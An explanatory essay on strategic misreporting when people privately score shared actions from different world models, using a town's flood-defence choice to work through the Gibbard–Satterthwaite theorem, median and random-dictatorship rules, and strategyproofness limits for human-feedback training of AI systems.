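# Strategic misreporting when people score shared actions in their own world models

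## How people score shared actions in their own world models

Strategic misreporting means giving a false account of one's preferences or beliefs to change what a group decides. Social choice theory and mechanism design both study it. Social choice theory is about how a group can turn its members' votes, rankings or ratings into one decision, and mechanism design is about which rules would give people with private information a reason to report it truthfully. Both usually start from a list of options that all members understand in the same way. Group decisions are harder when members describe the world in different terms, and one believes in things that another's world model doesn't include. They can still decide together if each member privately scores the available actions and the group combines only the scores, but members may not have a reason to report those scores honestly.

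### A town, a river and three scores

Three residents of a town on a river that floods will decide whether to build a dam, raise a levee (an embankment along the river's edge) or relocate the town. Each of these is an *action*, an option the group can choose, described so that everyone recognises it. Each resident has a *world model*, an account of what exists and how likely each result of an action is.

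Ana thinks in terms of flood loads, the force of water a structure has to bear. She is sure the dam would hold and gives the levee a 0.8 chance of holding. She values a town that stays dry where it stands at 10 and a town lost to flooding or relocation at 0. Ben believes the river is a living being that people can wrong. In his view, the dam would wrong it gravely, the levee somewhat, and relocation not at all. Chloe thinks in terms of trade. The levee suits her best, the dam would slightly reduce her business, and relocation would end it.

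Real people hold views like Ben's. In *When the Country breathes*, an article in the Australian Indigenous newspaper *Koori Mail*, Condie (2026) writes that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples have long understood rivers, mountains and winds as part of a living network of relations. The article describes Indigenous calls for a national framework that would give legal rights to Country, meaning land and waters understood as family, law and provider.

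A world model's *ontology* is the list of things and variables it posits, and the three ontologies here barely overlap. People can't directly observe most of what these ontologies contain. A gauge shows the height of the water, but Ana has to infer the load on the levee's weakest stretch, and no instrument measures a wrong done to a river. A quantity that a person infers and never directly observes is a *hidden variable*.

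Write Zᵢ for the hidden variables of person i. Write pᵢ(z | a) for the probability, in that person's view, that these variables take the values z if the group chooses action a, and uᵢ(z) for how much the person values that result. The person's *score* for the action is its expected value in their own model:

sᵢ(a) = Σ_z pᵢ(z | a) × uᵢ(z)

Ana's model has two possible results for the levee, so her sum has two terms: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Ben sums over degrees of wrong done to the river, and Chloe sums over volumes of trade. Each person gets one number between 0 and 10 for each action, and the town adds the numbers.

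| | Dam | Levee | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Chloe | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 10 |

The levee wins.

### Why values attach to hidden variables

Asking people about outcomes they can see does not avoid these problems, as John Wentworth explains in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Wentworth works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. In the opening example, an AI shows someone snapshots of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is under way in a distant country, but nothing in the snapshots reveals it. The person ranks that world equal to a peaceful one, although they would much prefer the peaceful one. If a few snapshots happen to include news reports of mass graves, the AI may conclude that the person only minds genocides that reach the news.

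People value the objects that their world models infer from the evidence of their senses, which is why uᵢ in the notation above takes hidden variables as its input. They care about what is really happening to these objects, including things they will never perceive, such as whether a smiling stranger is happy. They don't care about the physical world at its finest grain, and they valued trees and other people long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

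This means that someone may value the happiness of ghosts, and want the ghosts to be happy rather than merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world determines whether that person got what they wanted. Wentworth compares the question to a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in somebody else's model, correspond to the hidden variables in a given person's model, and to state what "correspond" means. There is probably no answer for ghosts, but there is one for trees, which form a pattern that even an alien could pick up because examining one tree teaches you something about the next.

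Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, later worked out when such a translation is guaranteed. They consider two people who make the same predictions about everything observable but explain them with different hidden variables. Each person's variable must account for the whole statistical link between two observables, so that once you know the variable, learning one observable doesn't help you predict the other. The first person can be certain that her variable is a function of the second person's, whichever such variable he uses, exactly when she could also work out hers from either observable alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition, because you can work it out from any large chunk of the gas. The condition is necessary because the second person could use either observable itself as his hidden variable, and hers would then have to be a function of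 that observable.

Suppose anyone could work out the size of a flood from either the upstream or the downstream gauge alone, and that only the flood links the two readings. Ana can then be sure that the size of the flood is a function of whatever Ben uses to explain the gauges. Ben can't be sure that the wrong done to the river is a function of whatever Ana uses, because no gauge reading determines it. They could agree on every future water level, and one could still score the dam 10 and the other 0.

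### Why they can vote on actions anyway

Ana and Ben both know what building the dam means, and each can trace its results through their own model. Ana can therefore vote with Ben without translating his river into flood loads.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) is the closest formal treatment of this arrangement. In it, an agent, such as a robot or a company, acts for several principals. Each principal has a separate model of the agent's task, with its own possible situations, probabilities and utility function (the uᵢ above). The models have to share only the available actions, the observations the agent can make and the number of time steps. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better for one principal without doing worse for another, where each principal judges by their own model. Critch and Russell prove that the Pareto-optimal policies are those that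 maximise some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each computed in that principal's own model. The town's total is a sum of this kind with equal weights.

Fixed weights are enough for a town that decides once, but not for a group that can make its choice depend on what it sees later. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30, so an even split gives each of them 20. If they agree instead that Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. An agent that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum cannot deliver 27 to both. To do that, the agent has to shift weight towards whoever predicted the colour better, which amounts to settling a bet between them.

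A deal is suspicious if two people each expect 27 from a cake that can give only one of them 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a similar case, in which two men both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing 0 and staying home 6, and each man gives himself a 0.9 chance of winning. The duel then scores 9 + 9 = 18, against 12 for peace. But no single probability could justify both men's preferences, because the first man's chance of winning would have to be above 0.6 for him to want the duel and below 0.4 for his opponent to want it. The encyclopedia calls this spurious unanimity, and adding up own-model scores does not protect against it. The town accepts that risk to avoid having to settle whose model is right.

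Wentworth also considers having people rank actions directly, as a fix for the AI that shows pictures, and finds three limits. People lack the processing power to predict everything an action will do. Even with unlimited processing power, their models may be too inaccurate to predict it. And their models may not include the action at all, as a premodern thinker's model would not have included genetic engineering. A dam, a levee and a move are familiar enough to avoid the third problem, but hardly the first two.

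Critch and Russell also assume that the principals all know one another's beliefs, so nobody in their set-up can lie about what they believe. They call this assumption critical. In the town, however, each resident computes their scores in private.

### Ana's lie and Ben's answer

A *mechanism* is a fixed rule that uses people's reports to choose an action and sometimes to set payments. The town's mechanism adds up the scores for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. A *misreport* is a stated score, belief or value that differs from the one the person holds.

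Ana's true scores are 10 for the dam and 8 for the levee, so she prefers the dam, but the levee wins when everyone scores honestly. Suppose she knows how the others will score and reports 0 for the levee, leaving her other scores unchanged. The levee's total drops from 24 to 16, so the dam wins with 19. By their true scores, Ana gains 2, Ben loses 6 and Chloe loses 1. Any report below 3 for the levee would also have worked, because the others give it 16 between them.

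Ben may anticipate this. He scores the dam 0 and the levee 6, and he knows relocation cannot win because its total cannot rise above 10. So he reports 10 for the levee, and it wins again, by 20 to 19.

| Reports | Dam | Levee | Relocation | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 19 | 24 | 10 | Levee |
| Ana gives the levee 0 | 19 | 16 | 10 | Dam |
| Ben answers by giving it 10 | 19 | 20 | 10 | Levee |

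None of the three can now do better by changing their own report. The town has its levee back because of two false numbers, and only because Ben guessed what Ana would do.

A mechanism is *strategyproof* if honest reporting is a best choice for each person whatever the others report. Ana's lie is a counterexample, so adding up scores is not strategyproof. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no rule for picking one winner from rankings of three or more options is strategyproof unless it always picks the same person's top choice.

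Ana may not find a profitable lie even when one exists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, voters often lack the detailed knowledge of other people's preferences that strategy requires. If Ana guesses wrong, lying can give her a worse result than honesty. Had Chloe scored the three actions 0, 3 and 5, the honest totals would have been 10, 17 and 15, and the levee would still have won. Ana's 0 would then have cut the levee's total to 9, and relocation, the action she likes least, would have won.

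Some philosophers also think that not all strategic voting is objectionable. Dowding and van Hees, whose 2008 argument the encyclopedia summarises, call a manipulation sincere when a voter backs a compromise that they prefer to whatever would otherwise win. The standard case is Ralph Nader's supporters who voted for Al Gore in 2000 to keep out George W. Bush. Ben's 10 fits this description well enough, but Ana's 0 doesn't, because she withheld support from a compromise she rates at 8. Both numbers are still misreports, and both are *strategic*, meaning that Ana and Ben gave them to change the decision.

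### Lies, mistakes and disagreements

Suppose the town clerk opens an unsigned ballot and finds a 0 beside the levee. Ana could have written it. So could an engineer who misread the soil survey and sincerely expects the levee to collapse. She is wrong about the levee, but she hasn't misreported, because she wrote down the score she actually holds. A resident who meant to write 8 and wrote 0 has misreported, but by accident rather than as a strategy. The 0 might also come from a neighbour of Ben's who believes it is wrong to embank a river at all, which is sincere disagreement. A better soil survey would change the engineer's score but not the neighbour's.

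A report is false in this sense when the number on the ballot differs from the number in the person's head. A mismatch between the number and reality is a different kind of failure, and a town that punished it would be punishing people for having unusual or mistaken world models. The clerk can't tell from the ballot alone which kind of mismatch occurred. Nor can the clerk tell whether Ana lied about what she values or about the levee's chance of holding, because claiming a chance of less than 0.3 would also have brought her score below 3.

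### A score has no natural zero or unit

Nothing in Ana's or Ben's preferences makes a 10 from Ana equal to a 10 from Ben, although the sums so far count them as equal.

Ana's scores get their meaning from the gambles she would accept. If she scores the dam at 10, the levee at 8 and relocation at 0, she is indifferent between having the levee for certain and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the dam and a 0.2 chance of relocation. Scores of 40, 32 and 0 would describe the same attitude to that lottery, and so would 15, 13 and 5. People can multiply all their scores by a positive number and add a constant without changing any choice they would make. The ratios between gaps on one person's scale stay the same. In all three versions of Ana's scores, the step from levee to dam is a quarter of the step from relocation to levee.

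The town's decision, however, can change when one person rescales her scores. If Ana writes 15, 13 and 5, every total rises by 5 and the levee still wins. Shifting her zero doesn't affect the ranking of the totals, although it does mean that Ben's 0 for the dam and Chloe's 0 for relocation need not be equally bad. If Ana writes 40, 32 and 0, the totals become 49, 48 and 10, and the dam wins. She has not lied about her preferences, but she has changed the unit, as one might change from metres to feet, and so multiplied her weight in the decision by four. A rule that everyone must score between 0 and 10 would stop her, but only by imposing a unit on each person.

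The economist Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether such comparisons make sense depends on what the numbers measure. Comparisons are hard to justify if the numbers measure pleasure, which each person feels only from the inside, and easier to defend if they measure something more objective, such as resources or what a person is able to do. Ben's scores measure wrongs to a river, so neither reading gives an obvious way to convert between his scores and Ana's.

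Some scores can be called false only once the group has fixed a scale. Until then, no fact about Ana makes 10 for the dam honest and 40 dishonest. But her 0 for the levee is dishonest on any scale, because it rates the levee the same as relocation, when she actually prefers the levee to a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the dam and a 0.3 chance of relocation.

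## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and the scoring of actions

Ana's lie worked because the town adds up scores, so the town might look for another rule that gives her no reason to lie. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem severely limits what it can find. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published the theorem in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. It concerns rules that take a ranking from each person, meaning a list of the options from best to worst. Suppose such a rule meets four conditions:

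- It always picks exactly one winner.
- It leaves nothing to chance, so the same rankings always give the same winner.
- At least three options can win, each for some combination of rankings.
- Each person may submit any ranking of the options.

If the rule is also strategyproof, it is *dictatorial*: there is one fixed person whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

With only two possible winners, an ordinary majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option. If the town removed relocation from its list, Ben and Chloe would outvote Ana and build the levee, and none of them could gain by lying. But someone has to decide which option to remove, and if the residents vote on that too, the whole procedure has three possible outcomes again and the theorem applies to it.

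Endriss (2019), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, points out that no natural voting rule always picks exactly one winner without a way to break ties. If the tie-break is fixed, such as alphabetical order, the theorem covers the rule. If the town draws lots, the results about chance further on apply instead.

Voters often know too little about one another to gain by lying. But Endriss considers full knowledge of the other ballots fairly realistic in small committees, and thinks anyone who wants protection against manipulation should assume the worst case anyway.

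### Why Ana and Ben cannot have their compromise

*Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (Demuynck, 2026) presents a proof by the economist Arunava Sen that starts with two voters and then adds the rest. Readers can follow the proof using only the town's options.

For now, the group is only Ana and Ben, without Chloe. Ana ranks the dam first, then the levee, then relocation, and Ben ranks them in reverse. No strategyproof rule that meets the four conditions can choose the levee for them, even though it looks like the obvious compromise.

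The proof relies on a fact about strategyproof rules. If the levee wins and one person then changes her ranking without moving anything from below the levee to above it, the levee must still win. Otherwise, someone could gain by misreporting. If she preferred the new winner to the levee under her old ranking, a person with that ranking could gain by reporting the new ranking. If she preferred the levee under her old ranking, she still does under the new one, so a person with the new ranking could gain by reporting the old one.

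It follows that an option wins whenever everyone ranks it first. If we start with any rankings for which it wins and move it to the top of each in turn, no other option overtakes it, so it keeps winning. It also follows that an option cannot win if both people prefer some other option to it. Suppose the levee won although both preferred the dam. If both moved the dam to the top of their rankings, the levee would still win, because the dam was already above it. But the dam would then be everyone's first choice, so it would have to win.

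Now suppose the rule picks the levee for Ana's and Ben's true rankings. If Ana swaps her bottom two options, both now rank relocation above the levee, so the levee cannot win. The dam cannot win either, because Ana would then have gained by lying, so relocation wins. It still wins if Ben then swaps his own bottom two, because it is still at the top of his list.

If we start again and Ben swaps first, both now prefer the dam to the levee, so the rule can't choose the levee. It can't choose relocation either, because Ben would have gained by lying. The dam therefore wins, and it still wins after Ana makes her swap.

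| Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Dam, levee, relocation | Relocation, levee, dam | Levee (supposed) |
| Dam, relocation, levee | Relocation, levee, dam | Relocation |
| Dam, levee, relocation | Relocation, dam, levee | Dam |
| Dam, relocation, levee | Relocation, dam, levee | Relocation if Ana swaps first, dam if Ben does |

The last row is a contradiction, because one pair of rankings can't have two winners. So the rule cannot have picked the levee. The same reasoning works for any two rankings with different favourites, so the winner is always Ana's favourite or Ben's.

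We still need to show that the same person gets their way every time. Suppose the rule picks the dam when Ana's favourite is the dam and Ben's is relocation. It must then do so however they rank the other options. If we move relocation up to second place on Ana's list and the dam up to second place on Ben's, the dam still wins. If relocation had won for some other pair of rankings with the same two favourites, it would also still win after the same change. But both cases would then have the same ballots, and the rule can't pick different winners from the same ballots.

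Next, suppose Ana changes her ranking to levee first, dam second and relocation last. The winner has to be her favourite or Ben's. If it were relocation, she could submit her old ranking and get the dam, which she prefers. So the levee wins, and Ana still gets her favourite.

Ana also gets her way if Ben changes his favourite. Suppose that Ana wants the dam, Ben wants the levee, and the levee wins. The argument just given for Ana also applies to Ben, so he would still get his way if he changed his favourite to the third option, relocation. But the dam wins when Ana wants the dam and Ben wants relocation, so the levee can't have won. If Ana and Ben take turns switching to whichever option is neither's favourite, they go through all six combinations of different favourites, and Ana gets her way in each. Every step needs a third option, which is why the theorem doesn't apply to votes between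 two options.

To bring Chloe back, we look only at the cases where Ana and Ben hand in identical ballots, and count them as a single voter. The resulting two-voter rule is strategyproof, so it has a dictator.

If Chloe is the dictator when Ana and Ben submit the same ballot, she is also the dictator when their ballots differ. Suppose she wanted the levee, but their differing ballots gave her the dam. Ana could bring back the levee by copying Ben's ballot, so she must prefer the dam, or she would gain by lying. Now suppose Ben shared Ana's ranking. If both reported it, the levee would win, and Ben could get the dam by submitting his original ballot instead. He would then gain by lying, which a strategyproof rule doesn't allow.

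If the dictator is the merged pair, then each ballot Chloe might cast leaves Ana and Ben with a two-person rule that has one of them as its dictator. Chloe's ballot can't affect which of them it is, because then she could sometimes lie to switch the winner from Ana's favourite to Ben's when she preferred Ben's. The same steps extend the proof to four voters, five and so on.

### Scores instead of rankings

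Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a more general result about *game forms*. It applies to the town's scores, even though they contain more information than rankings. A game form is any fixed procedure, without chance, in which the moves people choose determine an outcome. In the town, a move is a list of three numbers. If the residents scored the actions over several rounds, a move would be a complete plan for what to write in each round, given what had happened so far.

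A move is *dominant* for someone if no other move would serve them better, whatever the others do. Gibbard calls a game form straightforward if everyone has a dominant move for every preference order they might hold. Vlek (2009) states the result in *Allan Gibbard* that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, someone who can force any of those outcomes.

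A short argument extends the theorem from rankings to game forms. Suppose everyone had a dominant list of scores for every ranking they might hold. The town could then hire a clerk to collect residents' rankings and submit the dominant scores for each. No one could gain by lying to the clerk, because a truthful report would already get them the best possible ballot for their ranking. The whole procedure would be a strategyproof rule for choosing a winner from rankings, of the kind the theorem covers, so it would have a dictator.

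Gibbard's own proof used Arrow's theorem, which is about methods for combining individual rankings into one group ranking. Arrow showed that with three or more options, such a method must be dictatorial if it respects unanimous preferences and compares each pair of options without regard to the others. Vlek describes how Gibbard derived a group ranking from a voting rule by checking, for each pair of options, which would win if everyone moved that pair to the top of their list. If the rule is strategyproof and has three possible winners, this group ranking meets Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator, who is also the dictator of the voting rule.

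A more direct argument shows why scores don't help. Compare Ana, who scores the actions 10, 8 and 0, with a second Ana who scores them 10, 1 and 0. They rank the actions the same way, and if nothing is left to chance, each cares only about which action wins. Suppose that, with the other ballots fixed, their honest scores led to different winners. Both Anas would prefer the same one of those two winners, so the one who didn't get it would do better to copy the other's scores. A strategyproof rule without chance can therefore use only the order of each person's scores. Whether the residents add their scores, multiply them or first rescale them to a common range, someone will sometimes have a reason to lie if the sizes of the scores ever affect the result.

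The town also can't solve the problem by changing what the numbers mean. If it announced that a 0 means only "I would rather this didn't win", Ana's 0 for the levee would no longer be false, but her best ballot would still depend on what she expected Ben to write.

### Does every ranking come from some world model?

The theorem does not refer to world models. It applies in the same way whether Ana reached her ranking by calculating flood loads or by consulting the river, and its proof does not require her and Ben to believe in the same things. Their ontologies can matter only through the fourth condition, that each person may submit any ranking.

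People who share a world model can sometimes rule out some rankings. Suppose everyone in town agreed that only dry streets matter and that the dam keeps out more water than the levee. Then no one could sincerely rank the levee above the dam. If a group can rule out enough rankings, the theorem no longer applies, and there may be a strategyproof rule for those that remain.

This kind of exclusion fails with private ontologies, because some set of beliefs and values can produce any three scores. For example, a resident might believe that a guardian spirit watches over the valley and will enter one of three moods, depending on what the town does. If she is certain which action leads to which mood, and values the moods at 3, 9 and 5, she will score the dam 3, the levee 9 and relocation 5, and no gauge reading could prove her wrong.

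Knowing what she values would not rule out any scores. Suppose everyone knew that she cares only about whether the spirit stays, and that she values its staying at 10 and its leaving at 0. She would still score the dam 3, the levee 9 and relocation 5 if she thought the chances of its staying were 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. With these values, some set of beliefs would produce any given list of scores between 0 and 10, and therefore any ranking.

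This shows that someone could sincerely hold any ranking, but it doesn't show that anyone in the town does. A town that knows its residents well might accept a rule that is safe for the rankings they are likely to have. That would help only if the rankings that cause the trouble are far-fetched. The contradiction between Ana and Ben came from two rankings that put the levee last, and neither needs a strange world model. An engineer may think that a levee tempts people to stay where a larger flood will drown them, and so prefer the dam, then relocation, then the levee. Someone who sees the river as a living being may think that a dam wounds it in one place while a levee binds it along its whole length, and so prefer relocation, then the dam, then the levee.

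The argument proves less for some other sets of actions. If two of the options were the same levee at two different prices, practically everyone would prefer the cheaper one, whatever they believed about spirits. People can share attitudes to the actions themselves without sharing an ontology. Private ontologies remove one common reason for excluding rankings, which is that people agree about what the actions will lead to. If a group had no other reason, the theorem applies in full. To exclude a ranking anyway, the town would have to reject some residents' sincere ballots because it disapproved of their world models.

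### Single-peaked preferences and the median

Suppose the town has decided to build a levee and only has to choose its height. Ana wants 6 metres, Chloe 4 and Ben 1. Their preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

If the town built the average of the three heights, it would get about 3.7 metres, and Ana could raise that to 5 by asking for 10. The *median rule* picks the middle request instead, which is Chloe's 4 metres. Ana gains nothing by asking for 10, because 4 is still in the middle. She can only move the median by asking for less than 4, which would lower it further from what she wants. Ben wants less than 4 metres, and he can only raise the median. Chloe already has her favourite. Honest reporting is a best choice for everyone, and no one is a dictator.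 The theorem doesn't rule this out, because nobody is allowed to prefer both 1 metre and 6 metres to 4, so its fourth condition fails.

The original three actions also fit on a line, with the dam at one end, relocation at the other and the levee between them. Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rankings are all single-peaked along this line. Ana's favourite is the dam, Ben's is relocation and Chloe's is the levee, so the median is the levee. If Ana names relocation instead of the dam, she gets relocation, which she ranks last. If she names the levee, the outcome is still the levee. The median rule therefore gives the town the levee without any lies, although the proof above ruled out every non-dictatorial rule.

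The residents don't have to agree on what the line represents. Ana can think of it as running from the strongest structure to none, and Ben as running from the gravest wrong to none. It is enough that nobody ranks the middle option last. Two of the six possible rankings put it last, and those two produced the contradiction.

Suppose the engineer who distrusts levees takes Ana's place. She ranks the dam first, relocation second and the levee last. If she honestly names the dam, the median is the levee, her worst option. If she names relocation, it wins with two of the three votes, and she gets her second choice. The town can therefore rely on the median rule to prevent misreporting only as far as it is confident that nobody ranks the options this way. The rule also ignores how much people care, because it uses only their favourites.

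Options can differ in several respects, such as a levee's height and length. The town can then take a separate median for each, which remains strategyproof if what a person wants in one respect doesn't depend on what they get in another. Someone who wants a long levee only if it is also high doesn't meet that condition.

### Rules that use chance

Drawing lots gets around the theorem's second condition. The town could put the three ballots in a hat, draw one and do whatever its author ranked first. Under this rule, called *random dictatorship*, Ana has no reason to lie, because her ballot either decides the outcome or has no effect. The rule is fair in the sense that each resident has the same chance of deciding.

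*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) covers rules that turn rankings into a probability for each option. A rule is strategyproof if no one can ever raise their expected value by misreporting, whatever their scores. Gibbard showed that every strategyproof rule is a *mixture*, which selects at random, with fixed probabilities, from a set of simpler rules. Each simpler rule is either *unilateral*, meaning that only one person's ballot has any effect, or *duple*, meaning that only two fixed options can win.

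Random dictatorship mixes unilateral rules. An example built from duple rules is to draw two of the options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. In the town, the levee beats the dam, the levee beats relocation and the dam beats relocation, each by two votes to one. The levee therefore wins with probability 2/3 and the dam with probability 1/3. Here is what each resident expects from the two lotteries, by their own scores, compared with simply building the levee:

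| | Random dictatorship | Draw two, then majority vote | Levee for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 8.67 | 8 |
| Ben | 5.33 | 4 | 6 |
| Chloe | 6.33 | 9.67 | 10 |

Under random dictatorship each action has a 1/3 chance, so Ana expects (10 + 8 + 0)/3 = 6. All three residents would rather have the levee for certain. This conclusion doesn't require comparing Ana's points with Ben's, because each resident compares two numbers on their own scale. It also doesn't require the town to settle whose world model is right. But when the residents report honestly, random dictatorship still gives them the lottery instead of the levee they all prefer to it.

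The draw between two options does better for Ana and Chloe, but it has a flaw that these numbers don't show. If all three residents thought relocation was best, there would still be a 1/3 chance that it was left in the hat.

Gibbard, who introduced both lotteries as "unattractive examples", proved that these defects are unavoidable. If the town has at least three options and wants a strategyproof rule that never picks an option everyone ranks below another, it must use a mixture of dictatorships. If it also wants to ensure that the residents never all prefer another lottery to the one they get, it must have a single dictator. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) infers from Gibbard's work that random dictatorship with equal chances is the only strategyproof rule based on rankings that treats all voters alike and always picks an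 option if everyone ranks it first.

With lotteries, though, the sizes of people's scores affect which gambles they would accept, and a ranking doesn't record those sizes. A rule that asked for scores might therefore find better lotteries. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, Gibbard (1978) extended his result to procedures in which people choose from any finite set of moves, including numerical ballots. If everyone has a dominant move whatever their scores, the procedure again amounts to a mixture of unilateral and duple ones.

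Aanund Hylland studied rules that turn people's scores into lotteries over options, where the scores can be any numbers. He proved in a 1980 paper that, with at least three options, such a rule is strategyproof and always picks a unanimous favourite only if it is a random dictatorship, though people's chances of being the dictator need not be equal. The paper never appeared in a journal, but *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) states the theorem and gives a simpler proof.

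Their proof begins with people who are almost indifferent between two options. Suppose only Ana and Ben are voting. Ana's favourite is the dam, and Ben scores relocation at 10, the dam at 9.99 and the levee at 2. If Ben claimed that the dam was his favourite too, the rule would have to pick it, and he would get 9.99. Scoring honestly must therefore give him an expected score of at least 9.99, so the levee's chance can be at most 1 in 800. As Ben gets closer to indifference, that chance approaches zero. The rest of the proof shows that the levee also gets no chance under less extreme scores, and that the split of probability between the two favourites is fixed in advance.

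Random dictatorship can miss a much better compromise. Dutta and colleagues describe a thousand voters who each have a different favourite but all agree on the second-best option, which a random dictatorship never picks. They also found that Hylland's theorem doesn't hold if there is a smallest difference that people can feel between two options. In that case nobody can be as close to indifference as the proof requires, and other strategyproof rules exist. As that smallest difference shrinks towards zero, these rules approach random dictatorship.

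Lederer looks for exceptions by requiring only that voters with certain kinds of scores have no reason to lie. One of his rules picks an option for certain if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise runs a random dictatorship. Voters have no reason to lie under this rule if the gap between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last. With three voters and k = 1, Ana's gaps are 2 and 8, Ben's are 4 and 6, and Chloe's are 1 and 9, so none of them meets this condition. Ana could do better by naming the levee as her favourite, because together with Chloe's vote this would make the levee certain and give her 8 instead of 6. The residents' scores for the levee make it a good compromise but also leave this rule open to lies.

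### Labellers who train an AI system

AI developers face a version of the town's problem when they train systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people (labellers) compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. The developers fit a numerical reward to these comparisons and train the system to produce outputs with high reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that when labellers really disagree, fitting a reward is a way of combining preferences and no longer a purely statistical task. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that labellers who understand how the developers combine their preferences may misreport them. Its suggested defences include combination rules that are harder to manipulate and feedback forms that ask labellers for more than a choice between two outputs.

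*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the limits of such defences. In its model, each output has a list of numerical features, and a labeller's reward for an output is a weighted sum of those features. Each of the k labellers has their own weights. Each labeller compares a fixed set of n pairs of outputs and usually chooses the output with the higher reward in each pair. A strategic labeller answers as if they had different weights. Labellers care about the final *policy*, the way the trained system chooses its outputs. The developers want the policy with the highest average reward across labellers.

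A labeller can get an output she prefers by misreporting her preferences. For example, one labeller cares only about the first of two features, and the other only about the second. Output A has 0.5 of each, while output B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75, and the first labeller gets 0.5. If she instead answers as if she disliked the second feature as much as she likes the first, she lowers A's total to 0.5, just as Ana's 0 lowered the levee's score. B then wins, and she gets 0.75.

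One liar can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worst case for Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that aims for the highest total reward. All the labellers but one get a large reward from A and nothing from B. The remaining labeller gets nothing from A and a tiny reward from B, which is also rich in a feature that no one cares about. If that labeller pretends to care about the feature intensely, B wins. The others then get nothing, and the liar's gain can be arbitrarily small.

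The paper then shows that every strategyproof method has a worst case nearly as bad. The proof turns a vote into a training problem by giving each option its own feature. Each labeller's favourite is worth 1 to them, their second choice just under 1, and every other option almost nothing. Any strategyproof training method then works as a strategyproof voting rule. If the method is deterministic, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that it either has a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or can pick only two of the options. A method with a dictator does badly when all the other labellers share a different favourite that the dictator ranks second. With k labellers, the dictator's favourite gives an average reward of about 1/k, while the others' favourite would give nearly 1. A method that can pick only two options does badly when everyone's top two are other options.

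For methods that use chance, the paper applies Gibbard's theorem on mixtures to labellers who all have different favourites but share a second choice, like the thousand voters above. That second choice would average nearly 1, but the method has almost no chance of picking it.

In all these cases the average reward is at most 1/k of the best possible, so a strategyproof method cannot guarantee more than that share, which is a third with three labellers. These are worst cases, and a particular group may lose much less. In the town, random dictatorship has an expected total of 17.67, about 74% of the levee's 24. Both the bound and this percentage add up different people's rewards, so they assume that one person's point counts the same as another's.

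To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues use the median. Their method, which they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps:

1. For each labeller, find the weights that make their answers most likely. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that are still plausible given the limited number of answers.
3. Choose one plausible list of weights for each labeller and take the median weight for each feature. Do this for every possible combination, which gives a set of plausible medians.
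4. Rate each policy by the reward it would earn under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest rating.

The earlier bound does not apply to this method because the method is restricted to problems where the average features a policy can achieve fill a box, meaning that the system can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best policy for any set of weights then sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative. With an odd number of labellers, the median weight is positive exactly when most labellers' weights are, so the method in effect holds a separate majority vote on each feature, between more of it and less of it. Labellers cannot gain by lying in a majority vote between two options, so the method would be fully strategyproof if the developers knew each labeller's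 reported weights exactly.

In practice the weights are estimates, and an error in them can flip the sign of a median, which leaves some room for profitable lies. With high probability, the most a labeller can gain is roughly proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the possible gain. The factor κ is smaller when the pairs a labeller sees contain more information about every policy the system might adopt. Labellers can't influence κ through their answers, because it depends on which pairs they receive.

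The assumption about the box is strong. It fails for a system that writes answers, because an answer can't be both thorough and very short. It also fails for the town's three actions, because no combination of a dam, a levee and relocation lets the residents set safety, trade and respect for the river independently.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the chosen policy falls short of the best average reward, both when labellers are honest and when they follow any dominant strategy. The bound has two terms. Adding labellers reduces the first, which scales as √(d/k), but increases the second, which scales as k√(d/n). With ten times as many labellers, each has to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

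The first part depends on the median weight approaching the average weight as more labellers join. This happens if the labellers' weights are spread symmetrically, but it can fail in a lopsided population. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it 1. The average is 0.34, so the average reward is highest when the system turns the feature fully up. The median is −0.1, so the method turns it fully down, and adding more labellers from the same population doesn't change that.

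## Exaggeration and attempts to put scores on one scale

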